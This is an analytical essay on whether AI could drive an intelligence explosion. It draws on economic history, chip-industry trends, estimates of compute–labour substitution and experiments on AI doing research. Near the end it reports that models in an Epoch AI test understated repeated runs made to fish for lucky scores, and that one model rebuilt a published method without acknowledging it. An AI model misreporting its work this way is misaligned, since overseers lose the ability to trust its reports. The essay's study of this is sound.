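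American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and retailers, wholesalers and banks accounted for much of the gain outside the computer industry. David would have predicted this, but so would Oliner and Sichel, because companies had far more computers by then, so the revival doesn't favour either explanation. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) found little sign that the manufacturing industries that used computers most had faster productivity growth after the late 1990s. The small stock of computers probably explains much of the paradox up to about 1990, and the company data are strong evidence that reorganisation added several years to the delay.

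### Fast uptake: the web and smartphones

Other computer technologies spread very quickly. The number of websites grew from about 130 in the middle of 1993 to about 10,000 at the end of 1994 and about 100,000 at the start of 1996. The share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 77% in late 2016, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

Varian (2010), in *Computer Mediated Transactions*, attributes the speed of innovation on the web to its components, which were programming languages, protocols and software libraries that nobody had to manufacture, stock or ship. A programmer in Finland could release a tool, and people around the world could combine it with others the same week.

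This explains how developers could create services so quickly, but people also had to adopt them. A person could start using the web with a computer and telephone line they already had, and didn't need an employer to redesign anyone's job. They could also try it without giving anything up, unlike a bank replacing its mainframe. Manufacturing isn't always slow either, since factories were soon making hundreds of millions of smartphones a year. Phone companies connected early smartphones by having them share IPv4 addresses instead of waiting for IPv6.

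The web also had a long preparation that its growth figures leave out. By 1993, the Internet's basic protocols had been in use for ten years, and millions of homes and offices had personal computers. The length of a delay depends a good deal on which invention the historian counts as the beginning. If it is the ARPANET, in 1969, the web's success looks slow.

### Using computers and improving them

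Historians and economists write about electric motors and IPv6 because the delays were long and surprising. Technologies that spread without trouble leave less to explain. Writers also copy established stories, and Haigh complains of almost identical paragraphs about the software crisis in one history after another. Cases chosen in this way can prove that a bottleneck can last for decades and show how it works, but they can't show how long a typical one lasts. To estimate that, someone would need to choose a set of technologies without knowing how they turned out.

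The cases also mostly concern people who used computers, and slow adoption did not stop computers from improving. The hundredfold growth in computing capacity came in the same decades when Solow and others could find no benefit from it. Bresnahan and Greenstein explain why computers improved faster than organisations learned to use them. Engineers who design chips and software build on shared scientific knowledge, and a company can sell one successful design millions of times. Co-invention happens separately in each organisation, and what an engineering firm learns is of limited use to an insurer. A better training method for AI is like the chip design, because a company can apply it to every copy of its next model. Forty years of delay in factories is therefore good evidence about how slowly AI might change the economy, but weak evidence about how slowly AI research might go.

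OS/360 is the exception, because the people delayed there were building the computer system itself. It is the most relevant case for automated AI research, which would also add many workers to a software project. Copies of an AI that already knew the project would need no training, which removes one of the two causes of delay in Brooks's law. In the earlier example, ten such recruits would let the team finish in about six weeks instead of eight. But if every pair still had to talk for an hour a week, a team with twenty recruits would need seven and a half weeks, longer than with ten. Trammell's point about the tools for dividing and recombining research concerns this time spent communicating, which AI workers could reduce by communicating faster than people or by needing to do so less often.

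## Historical cases: how computer hardware kept improving

While organisations were slowly learning to use computers, chips improved at a steady rate. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a leading chip was doubling every year. He later changed the period to two years, and the pattern became known as Moore's law. It is an observed trend rather than a law of physics. It held roughly for about half a century, even though engineers kept meeting obstacles that looked likely to end it.

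### The rising cost of Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. They divided the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By 2014 the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 for the same rate of progress, so research productivity had halved about every ten years. Thorstad cites this finding to argue against an intelligence explosion.

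A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal rate of progress. Later doublings added far more transistors to a chip than early ones, so the need for more researchers is hardly surprising. Each researcher in 2014 was adding over 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in 1971.

For recursive self-improvement, the useful comparison is between growth in chip density and growth in research effort. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times and effort about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. In the terms used for algorithms, that would be a return to research, r, of about 5, well above the threshold of 1.

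Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose AI did all of this research, and each doubling of density also doubled the amount of research AI could do. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months, and an endless series of doublings would take less than five years in total. On these assumptions, Bloom and colleagues' finding supports the case for an explosion, though it is often quoted as evidence against one, because the research needed for each doubling grew much more slowly than chip density did.

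The assumptions are the weak part of this argument. The spending that Bloom and colleagues counted paid for laboratories and equipment as well as people, and better reasoning by AI can't replace a clean room. A denser chip also can't run more AI until manufacturers produce it in quantity. By the fourth doubling in the example, the industry would have less than five months to re-equip its factories. We also can't assume that research on algorithms has the same returns as research on chips.

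### Heat and the end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A slide by the computer architect John Hennessey (2020) gives the relevant formula:

power = frequency × capacitance × voltage²

In each new generation, engineers shrank the transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their old size, which halved its area. Its voltage and its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt) also fell to about 0.7 of their old values, and it could switch 1.4 times as often. Power use is proportional to switching rate times capacitance times voltage squared, so each transistor used about half as much power as before (1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7²). A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without producing more heat.

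In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. If voltage stays the same, the calculation becomes 1.4 × 0.7 × 1, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice the heat. According to a blog post by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that the heat from each square centimetre of a future chip would approach that of a nuclear reactor's core. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stalled at around 3 billion.

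Designers stopped raising the clock speed and spent the extra transistors on more *cores*, which are separate processors on one chip. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) warned that heat might soon limit the number of cores too. Amdahl's law also limited how much extra cores could help. According to Cadence, the performance of a single processor grew by 50% a year at its peak, doubling in less than two years, but has lately grown by only 3.5% a year, a rate at which doubling takes about twenty years.

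Engineers therefore worked around this bottleneck without removing it. Their solution suited AI very well, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that thousands of small cores can do in parallel. It helped much less with work in which each step depends on the last. Trammell and Ord both argue that such work will set the minimum time for a round of AI improvement, and researchers can no longer count on a much faster processor every two years to shorten that time.

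### The gap between processors and memory

A processor has to fetch data before it can calculate anything. Memory chips held more data as their transistors shrank, but the time needed to fetch an item fell by only about 7% a year, while processors improved by up to 50% a year. At those rates, processors become about 58 times as fast over a decade and memory only about twice as fast, so processors spend more of their time waiting for data.

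The main remedy was the *cache*, a small, fast memory on the processor chip that holds recently used data. Suppose the cache responds in 1 nanosecond and main memory in 100. If the processor finds what it needs in the cache 95% of the time, the average wait is about 6 nanoseconds, and at 99% it is about 2. The 1% of requests that go to main memory then account for half of the total waiting time, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

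Caches work because most programs use the same data repeatedly. They help less when a program reads through a huge amount of data before reusing any of it. A language model does this when it writes, because the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for each new piece of text. Companies answer many users at the same time so that each read serves all of them, and they buy expensive stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor. These methods ease the bottleneck, but memory is still slower than the processor.

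### Thirty years of work on extreme ultraviolet light

Chip makers print circuits with *lithography*, in which they shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. Engineers knew as early as the 1980s that the deep ultraviolet light they planned to use would eventually have too long a wavelength.

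The replacement was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength less than a tenth as long. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes its slow progress. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the first images in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe them. That same year, American reviewers rejected a proposal from Bell Laboratories, arguing that nobody would ever need such small features on silicon. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors.

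Air and glass absorb EUV light, so a machine that prints chips with it has to work in a vacuum and use almost flawless mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second. A research consortium led by Intel planned to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. In 2005 the light source was still too weak and the masks had defects, and a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." The first products containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019.

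Moore's law continued while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was delayed, because engineers stretched the older method, deep ultraviolet lithography, far beyond its expected limit by printing each layer in several passes. The Dutch company ASML estimates that one generation of chip needs 34 lithography steps with deep ultraviolet light and nine with EUV. The older method's success made EUV less urgent for a time, which probably contributed to the delay.

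The industry eventually removed the bottleneck by spending billions on it. ASML alone spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, and Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC agreed in 2012 to contribute a combined $6 billion. The price of one machine rose from $15–20 million for those ordered in 2001 to about $350 million by 2023. According to Yen's *EUV lithography*, an improved version became available in 2024.

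This history partly supports Gwern's argument that progress needs only one approach to work. Companies spent heavily on X-rays, electron beams and ion beams, which all failed, while a method that experts had ranked lower succeeded. But the number of approaches shrank as the technology matured. Nikon gave up on EUV in 2011, and ASML is now the only company that makes EUV machines, so every manufacturer of the most advanced chips depends on ASML.

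The case also shows that an industry can double its output every two years while depending on inventions that take thirty years to develop. Researchers began work on EUV decades before anyone needed it. If AI made the rest of chip development ten times faster, the industry would need its next such invention ten times sooner, and its researchers would have started too late. AI could help them design it, but they would still have to build and test prototypes. Some of the EUV delay had political and financial causes, such as the exclusion of Japanese suppliers from the American consortium, and better engineering would not have shortened those delays.

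### Computers that help to build computers

Engineers design chips on computers, because nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. Programmers use existing compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into machine instructions, to build new ones. Computing has therefore been improving itself, in a loose sense, for decades. Over that time it has grown exponentially, but its growth rate has not kept rising.

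Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, tried to strengthen this feedback. In a 1962 paper he proposed using computers to augment human intellect. In the passage that Nielsen (2015) quotes, he described this as "a way of life" that combined human intuition with powerful machines and methods, rather than a set of clever tricks. His strategy, which he called bootstrapping, was for a team to build tools that helped it build better tools. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, linked documents and video conferencing.

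*Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) repeats the computer scientist Alan Kay's explanation for why the wider vision never caught on. Kay said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and most people don't want to learn the violin. This accounts for the lack of customers, but not for why Engelbart's own team, which had learned to use his system, didn't advance much faster than everyone else.

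Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from this in an online debate in November 2008. Hanson had imagined a company whose tools improved each other so quickly that it could more or less take over the world. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone, because Engelbart had seen very early which tools would matter, computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, and a skilled team worked on them for years. Since even these conditions produced nothing like a takeover, Hanson doubted that a small AI team would do much better.

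Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the human part of the loop had stayed fixed, because better computers never led to better brains for designing computers. A word processor makes it easier to move paragraphs around, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart had overestimated the mechanical share of the work by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20% would be only 2%. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would change the part that had stayed fixed, so Yudkowsky saw little reason to expect past trends to continue.

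Yudkowsky used compilers to show how a program can improve itself and still stall. If a compiler makes itself 20% faster, and each gain lets it find another one a fifth as large, the gains are 20%, 4%, 0.8% and so on, and never add up to more than 25%. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion of a war game, but then ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky expected a more capable AI either to stall in this way or to improve very quickly, because steady growth would need returns to diminish at just the right rate.

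Yudkowsky had suggested that computers made office workers only about 10% more productive, which Hanson found hard to believe. Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when many earlier inventions had made further inventions easier. Yudkowsky answered that the gains that matter are those used to make still better tools, and that most office work doesn't contribute to this.

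Yudkowsky's explanation of the past is convincing, and it agrees with the models of partial automation, in which tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. His claim that there is little room between a fizzle and a takeoff is harder to accept. In the chip industry, revenue from better chips paid for more research, which produced even better chips, yet growth stayed close to a constant rate for four decades. He could reply that people were still part of that loop and that companies planned their work around a shared timetable.

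He also pointed out that a team gains little from better tools if most of the progress it relies on comes from outsiders. If a company produces 1% of the advances it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. An EUV machine has parts from about 5,000 suppliers, so no chip company could have produced all the advances it needed. An AI company that improves its own algorithms on chips it already has produces a much larger share of the advances it uses, so Engelbart's experience is weaker evidence about it.

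### What more computing power achieved

Computing power can grow exponentially without exponential growth in what computers achieve. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of both in five fields. The table shows the gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure | Gain from 10 times the computing power |
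|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F smaller |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |

Each further gain of the same size took another tenfold increase in computing power, so computing power had to grow exponentially for results to improve linearly. Thompson and colleagues conclude that progress in such fields will slow if computing power stops getting cheaper, because each step will then cost ten times as much as the last. Computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in results, but that share includes the effect of new algorithms that programmers needed to use bigger machines. The evidence is uneven, with 104 data points for Go and only five for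 protein folding.

Linear progress can still add up to large gains. A millionfold increase in computing power adds about 1,450 points to a chess program's rating, roughly the gap between a casual club player and the world champion.

The larger objection is that the straight line depends on the choice of scale. This also weakens Thorstad's use of such results. In chess, a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by about four. Measured in odds, a program with a thousand times the computing power is about 65 times better. Returns still diminish, but the gains now grow with each step. Temperature error has a different problem. It can't fall below zero, so it can't improve in a straight line forever.

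We can't tell from the data which curve is right, even if we keep the original measures. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, the form economists usually assume, in which each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the result by a fixed factor. For chess, the straight line accounted for 88% of the variation and the power law for 80%. For Go, the straight line accounted for 49% and the power law for 63%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since those for the power law refer to variation in the logarithm of the rating.

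For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how much useful AI research a system can do. The feedback could be strong if each tenfold increase in computing power quadrupled that amount, but it would soon fade if each increase only added the same fixed amount. The data on chess ratings and temperature errors are consistent with either possibility.

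## Statistical estimates from AI company data

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate of σ for research at leading AI companies by looking at how the companies' purchases changed with prices. This approach is more direct than using records from chess and weather forecasting, which can't show how much AI research depends on compute.

### Inferring σ from prices

Suppose salaries double relative to the price of compute. A company that keeps its costs down will then use more compute per researcher, and how much more depends on σ, because the ratio of compute to staff rises by a factor of 2^σ. That is a rise of 41% if σ is 0.5, and a fourfold rise if σ is 2. In general,

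ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. On a graph of the two logarithms, σ is the slope of the line.

Whitfill and Wu put together 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from company accounts where they could, mostly DeepMind's, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Their headcounts don't separate researchers from operations and product staff. They priced compute at cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

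The estimate of σ from these data was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending, which is what happens when two inputs are substitutes.

The second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. If T is the compute for training a frontier model, the equation becomes

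ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

This time σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two inputs perfect complements. Extra researchers would then achieve nothing without extra experiments. The result reversed because an experiment of nearly full size became more expensive relative to a researcher. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew quickly enough to outweigh this. Wages still fell as a share of spending, as we would expect if companies couldn't replace experiments with researchers.

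Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different samples and with different methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

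They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. A σ of 0.89 makes compute and labour complements and limits research speed to roughly 325 times today's if the two have equal weight. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be slightly above 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

### The assumption about research compute

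The weakest part of the data is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report that OpenAI's research spending was a third of its training spending in 2024. They call research compute their coarsest variable and warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

We can see why by putting K = T/3 into the second equation. Training compute is then on both sides, and most of it cancels, leaving

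ln H = σ ln(pT/w) + constant

Research compute has dropped out of the estimate. The number of near-frontier experiments has too, because a fixed ratio of K to T means that every company could run the same number every year. The data therefore show only whether headcounts moved with the cost of a full-scale training run relative to wages, not how companies trade off experiments against researchers.

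Headcounts and that relative cost both rose over the decade, which under this equation would suggest a σ above zero, though not necessarily above 1. The published estimate is lower because the regression included separate effects for training compute and prices, and σ was calculated from the price effect alone.

If the headcounts had been random numbers, unrelated to prices or training compute, the left side of the regression would still contain training compute. The regression would therefore tend to give training compute a coefficient of 1 and prices a coefficient of 0, which is exactly the pattern that perfect complements would produce. The method tends to give zero when the data contain no information, although the second result isn't a mathematical certainty. The close fit, which accounts for 98% of the variation, is also unimpressive because training compute is on both sides.

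Whitfill and Wu argue for the second version on the grounds that adding training compute to the first changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if the first were right. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so the estimate was likely to change whichever version was right.

The same assumption weakens the first result. It actually measures how training compute per employee rose as chips got cheaper, but companies had other reasons to train bigger models, such as finding that they worked better.

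Other evidence casts doubt on the one-third ratio. Epoch AI notes that the reported $1 billion for research was only part of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years, and that nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. The multiple was about seven for Z.ai and three for MiniMax. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates would be distorted, though the constant would absorb an error of the same factor every year. There is no public data series to check the ratio against.

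The study is useful for showing what data an answer would need, but neither number should change anyone's view much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and other economists, calls these findings inconclusive.

### How fast algorithms improve

Even if σ were known, a forecast would also require estimates of how quickly algorithms improve and how much research that takes. Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the part of AI progress that growth in training compute doesn't explain.

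Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

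That sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on k, which is estimated from four models in each family. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this.

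### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption with experiments. An earlier study had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing well-known improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

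Most of the improvements each cut the compute needed for training by less than half. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Unlike the rest, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer saved proportionally more compute at larger scales. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one that took larger models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold from all sources. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the transformer and the 2022 discovery that companies should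 train smaller models on more data.

This means measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new algorithms. Suppose a company builds the same kind of transformer every year with more compute each time. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress would stop if the company stopped adding compute.

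Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how this could limit a software intelligence explosion. In the usual model, capability is A × T, so algorithms that are ten times better always make AI ten times more capable. They compare this with

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the company lacks the compute to take advantage of the better algorithms. A million automated researchers working on fixed chips would therefore produce designs that nobody could use. Raising T to 1,000 as well multiplies capability by 100.

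Fixed compute could also prevent researchers from finding such algorithms. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson reports that the improvements that help most at scale are roughly those that take the most compute to find and validate.

But the history may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so they had good reason to develop methods that suited it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might instead find ways to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. They also note that better algorithms have cut the cost of matching the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is small by today's standards, about 700-fold, or around 2.5-fold a year for the same performance.

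Gundlach and colleagues' large estimates also rest on a long extrapolation. Their biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and leading models have many thousands of times more. They say better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Their evidence that some gains depend on scale is strong, but the 88% share is much less certain. A leading company that stopped buying chips would also keep the large-scale gains its existing chips allow, but would lose the further gains that come from scaling up.

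### Returns to research when compute is fixed

The returns to research, r, measure how fast efficiency grows relative to the research effort behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate r. The simplest method assumes steady growth and divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow about threefold a year, which makes r about 1, the threshold for acceleration in the simplest models.

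The result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress, so the table uses several from the literature while keeping growth in research effort at threefold a year. Its last column assumes that the supply of compute is fixed and that σ is exactly 1. More AI researchers then raise research effort only in proportion to labour's share of it, so r times that share has to exceed 1. The column uses a share of one third, in line with the estimate of researchers' salaries as a share of training costs.

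| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small scale) | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.70 |

Every figure in the last column is below 1. Algorithms would have to improve more than 27-fold a year to pass the threshold, and only rates near the top of Ho and colleagues' range are that high. This shortfall is a stronger objection to a software intelligence explosion than the estimates of σ, because it holds even if labour and compute aren't complements.

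The objection depends on compute for experiments being fixed. Davidson replied that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If so, both inputs grow and the middle column applies. But if only near-frontier experiments count, the last column is the better guide, and may even be too generous.

The measure of research effort is also doubtful. Erdil and colleagues explain that a narrow measure, such as staff at leading companies, usually grows faster than a broad one that includes everyone whose ideas the companies use. Leading AI companies borrow heavily from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher than in the table. Studies that measure effort by counting published papers have produced central estimates of r above 1 for language models and computer vision, but with great uncertainty. A count of papers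 on language also leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the image recognition technique that the transformer relies on.

Erdil and colleagues found that in many of the fields they examined, no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference. Effort surely does make a difference, so this result shows how limited the data are. In AI, staff, compute and efficiency have all grown quickly and fairly steadily together, which makes it hard to determine statistically which input was responsible for progress.

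### Experiments that would separate labour from compute

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials, which could separate the effects of compute and labour. The simplest version would give similar research teams the same problem and time but different compute budgets. The CES formula depends on the ratio of compute to labour, so cutting a team's compute to a hundredth of the usual amount changes that ratio as much as hiring a hundred times as many researchers would, and is much cheaper.

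If the inputs have equal weight, the formula predicts that such a team would work at 10% of its normal speed when σ is 1, about 6% when σ is 0.83 and about 4% when σ is 0.71. The last two values of σ correspond to ceilings of 32 and 6. These predictions are further apart than those for doubled labour, so a trial with many teams might distinguish between them. The trial would need to last long enough for teams to change how they work. Otherwise, it would overstate how essential compute is.

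To test whether discoveries made with little compute still help at large scale, which randomised budgets wouldn't show, researchers could take a broad sample of methods developed in small training runs and try them in progressively larger ones. If most kept their advantage, a company could rely on small experiments, and the case for counting only near-frontier ones would weaken. Researchers could also train models with old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, to find out how much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from better data.

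The largest of these tests would cost as much as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could run them. Outside researchers could run smaller versions, but they would have to extrapolate the results to the scale the disagreement is about.

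## Experiments on AI doing software and research work

Researchers outside the AI companies have mostly run experiments to find out which parts of software and research work AI can do at all, since the parts it can't do may become bottlenecks. This is a simpler question than how labour trades off against compute.

### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known early experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, with 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.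 When they could, most used an AI code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Programmers in the trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect even though they had reported the task times themselves. Estimates based on researchers' impressions of their own speed therefore deserve some suspicion.

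METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

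METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

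Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the programmer doesn't submit the five tasks that AI helps with, the trial will find no saving. The first trial had some of this problem too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

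Programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, working on one task while an agent finished another, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in its raw results. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20% using values chosen to favour a large effect. Any such correction depends on guesses about tasks and people missing from the data.

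In a later pilot, METR gave all participants the same task and let them all use AI. They had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further) run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people randomly assigned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those given the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the change of model alone. The first trial's slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. However, speeding up one program is the kind of task that suits AI best, because success can be measured by timing the program.

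### Inventing a training method

AI research also requires new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI tested Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 25 AI chips for five days, and no internet access. Epoch AI scored the models' methods by how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method they achieved.

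On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the improvement, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for this and removed gains made outside the rules, 15% remained, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same name, puts Fable 5's figure at 2%, which the summary treats as no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone who wanted to use the results would have had to check all of them, which would use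 up some of the time that AI saves.

Epoch AI then tested newer models that had probably encountered SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it too, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

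The test is hard. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it was a success, and most human researchers who spent 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a new method would presumably not find one as good. It would be fairer to compare the models with a group of people given the same budget. But the difficulty of finding a new method is less of an excuse for models that failed even though they already knew the answer. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

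### Open-ended research questions

SDPO's inventors had left a score to beat, but much research has no such target, because part of the work is deciding what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of AI usage and a separate budget for chips. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would any conference submission.

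The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing failing machines and producing complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues asked beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents also started with hypotheses much like the human authors' first ones.

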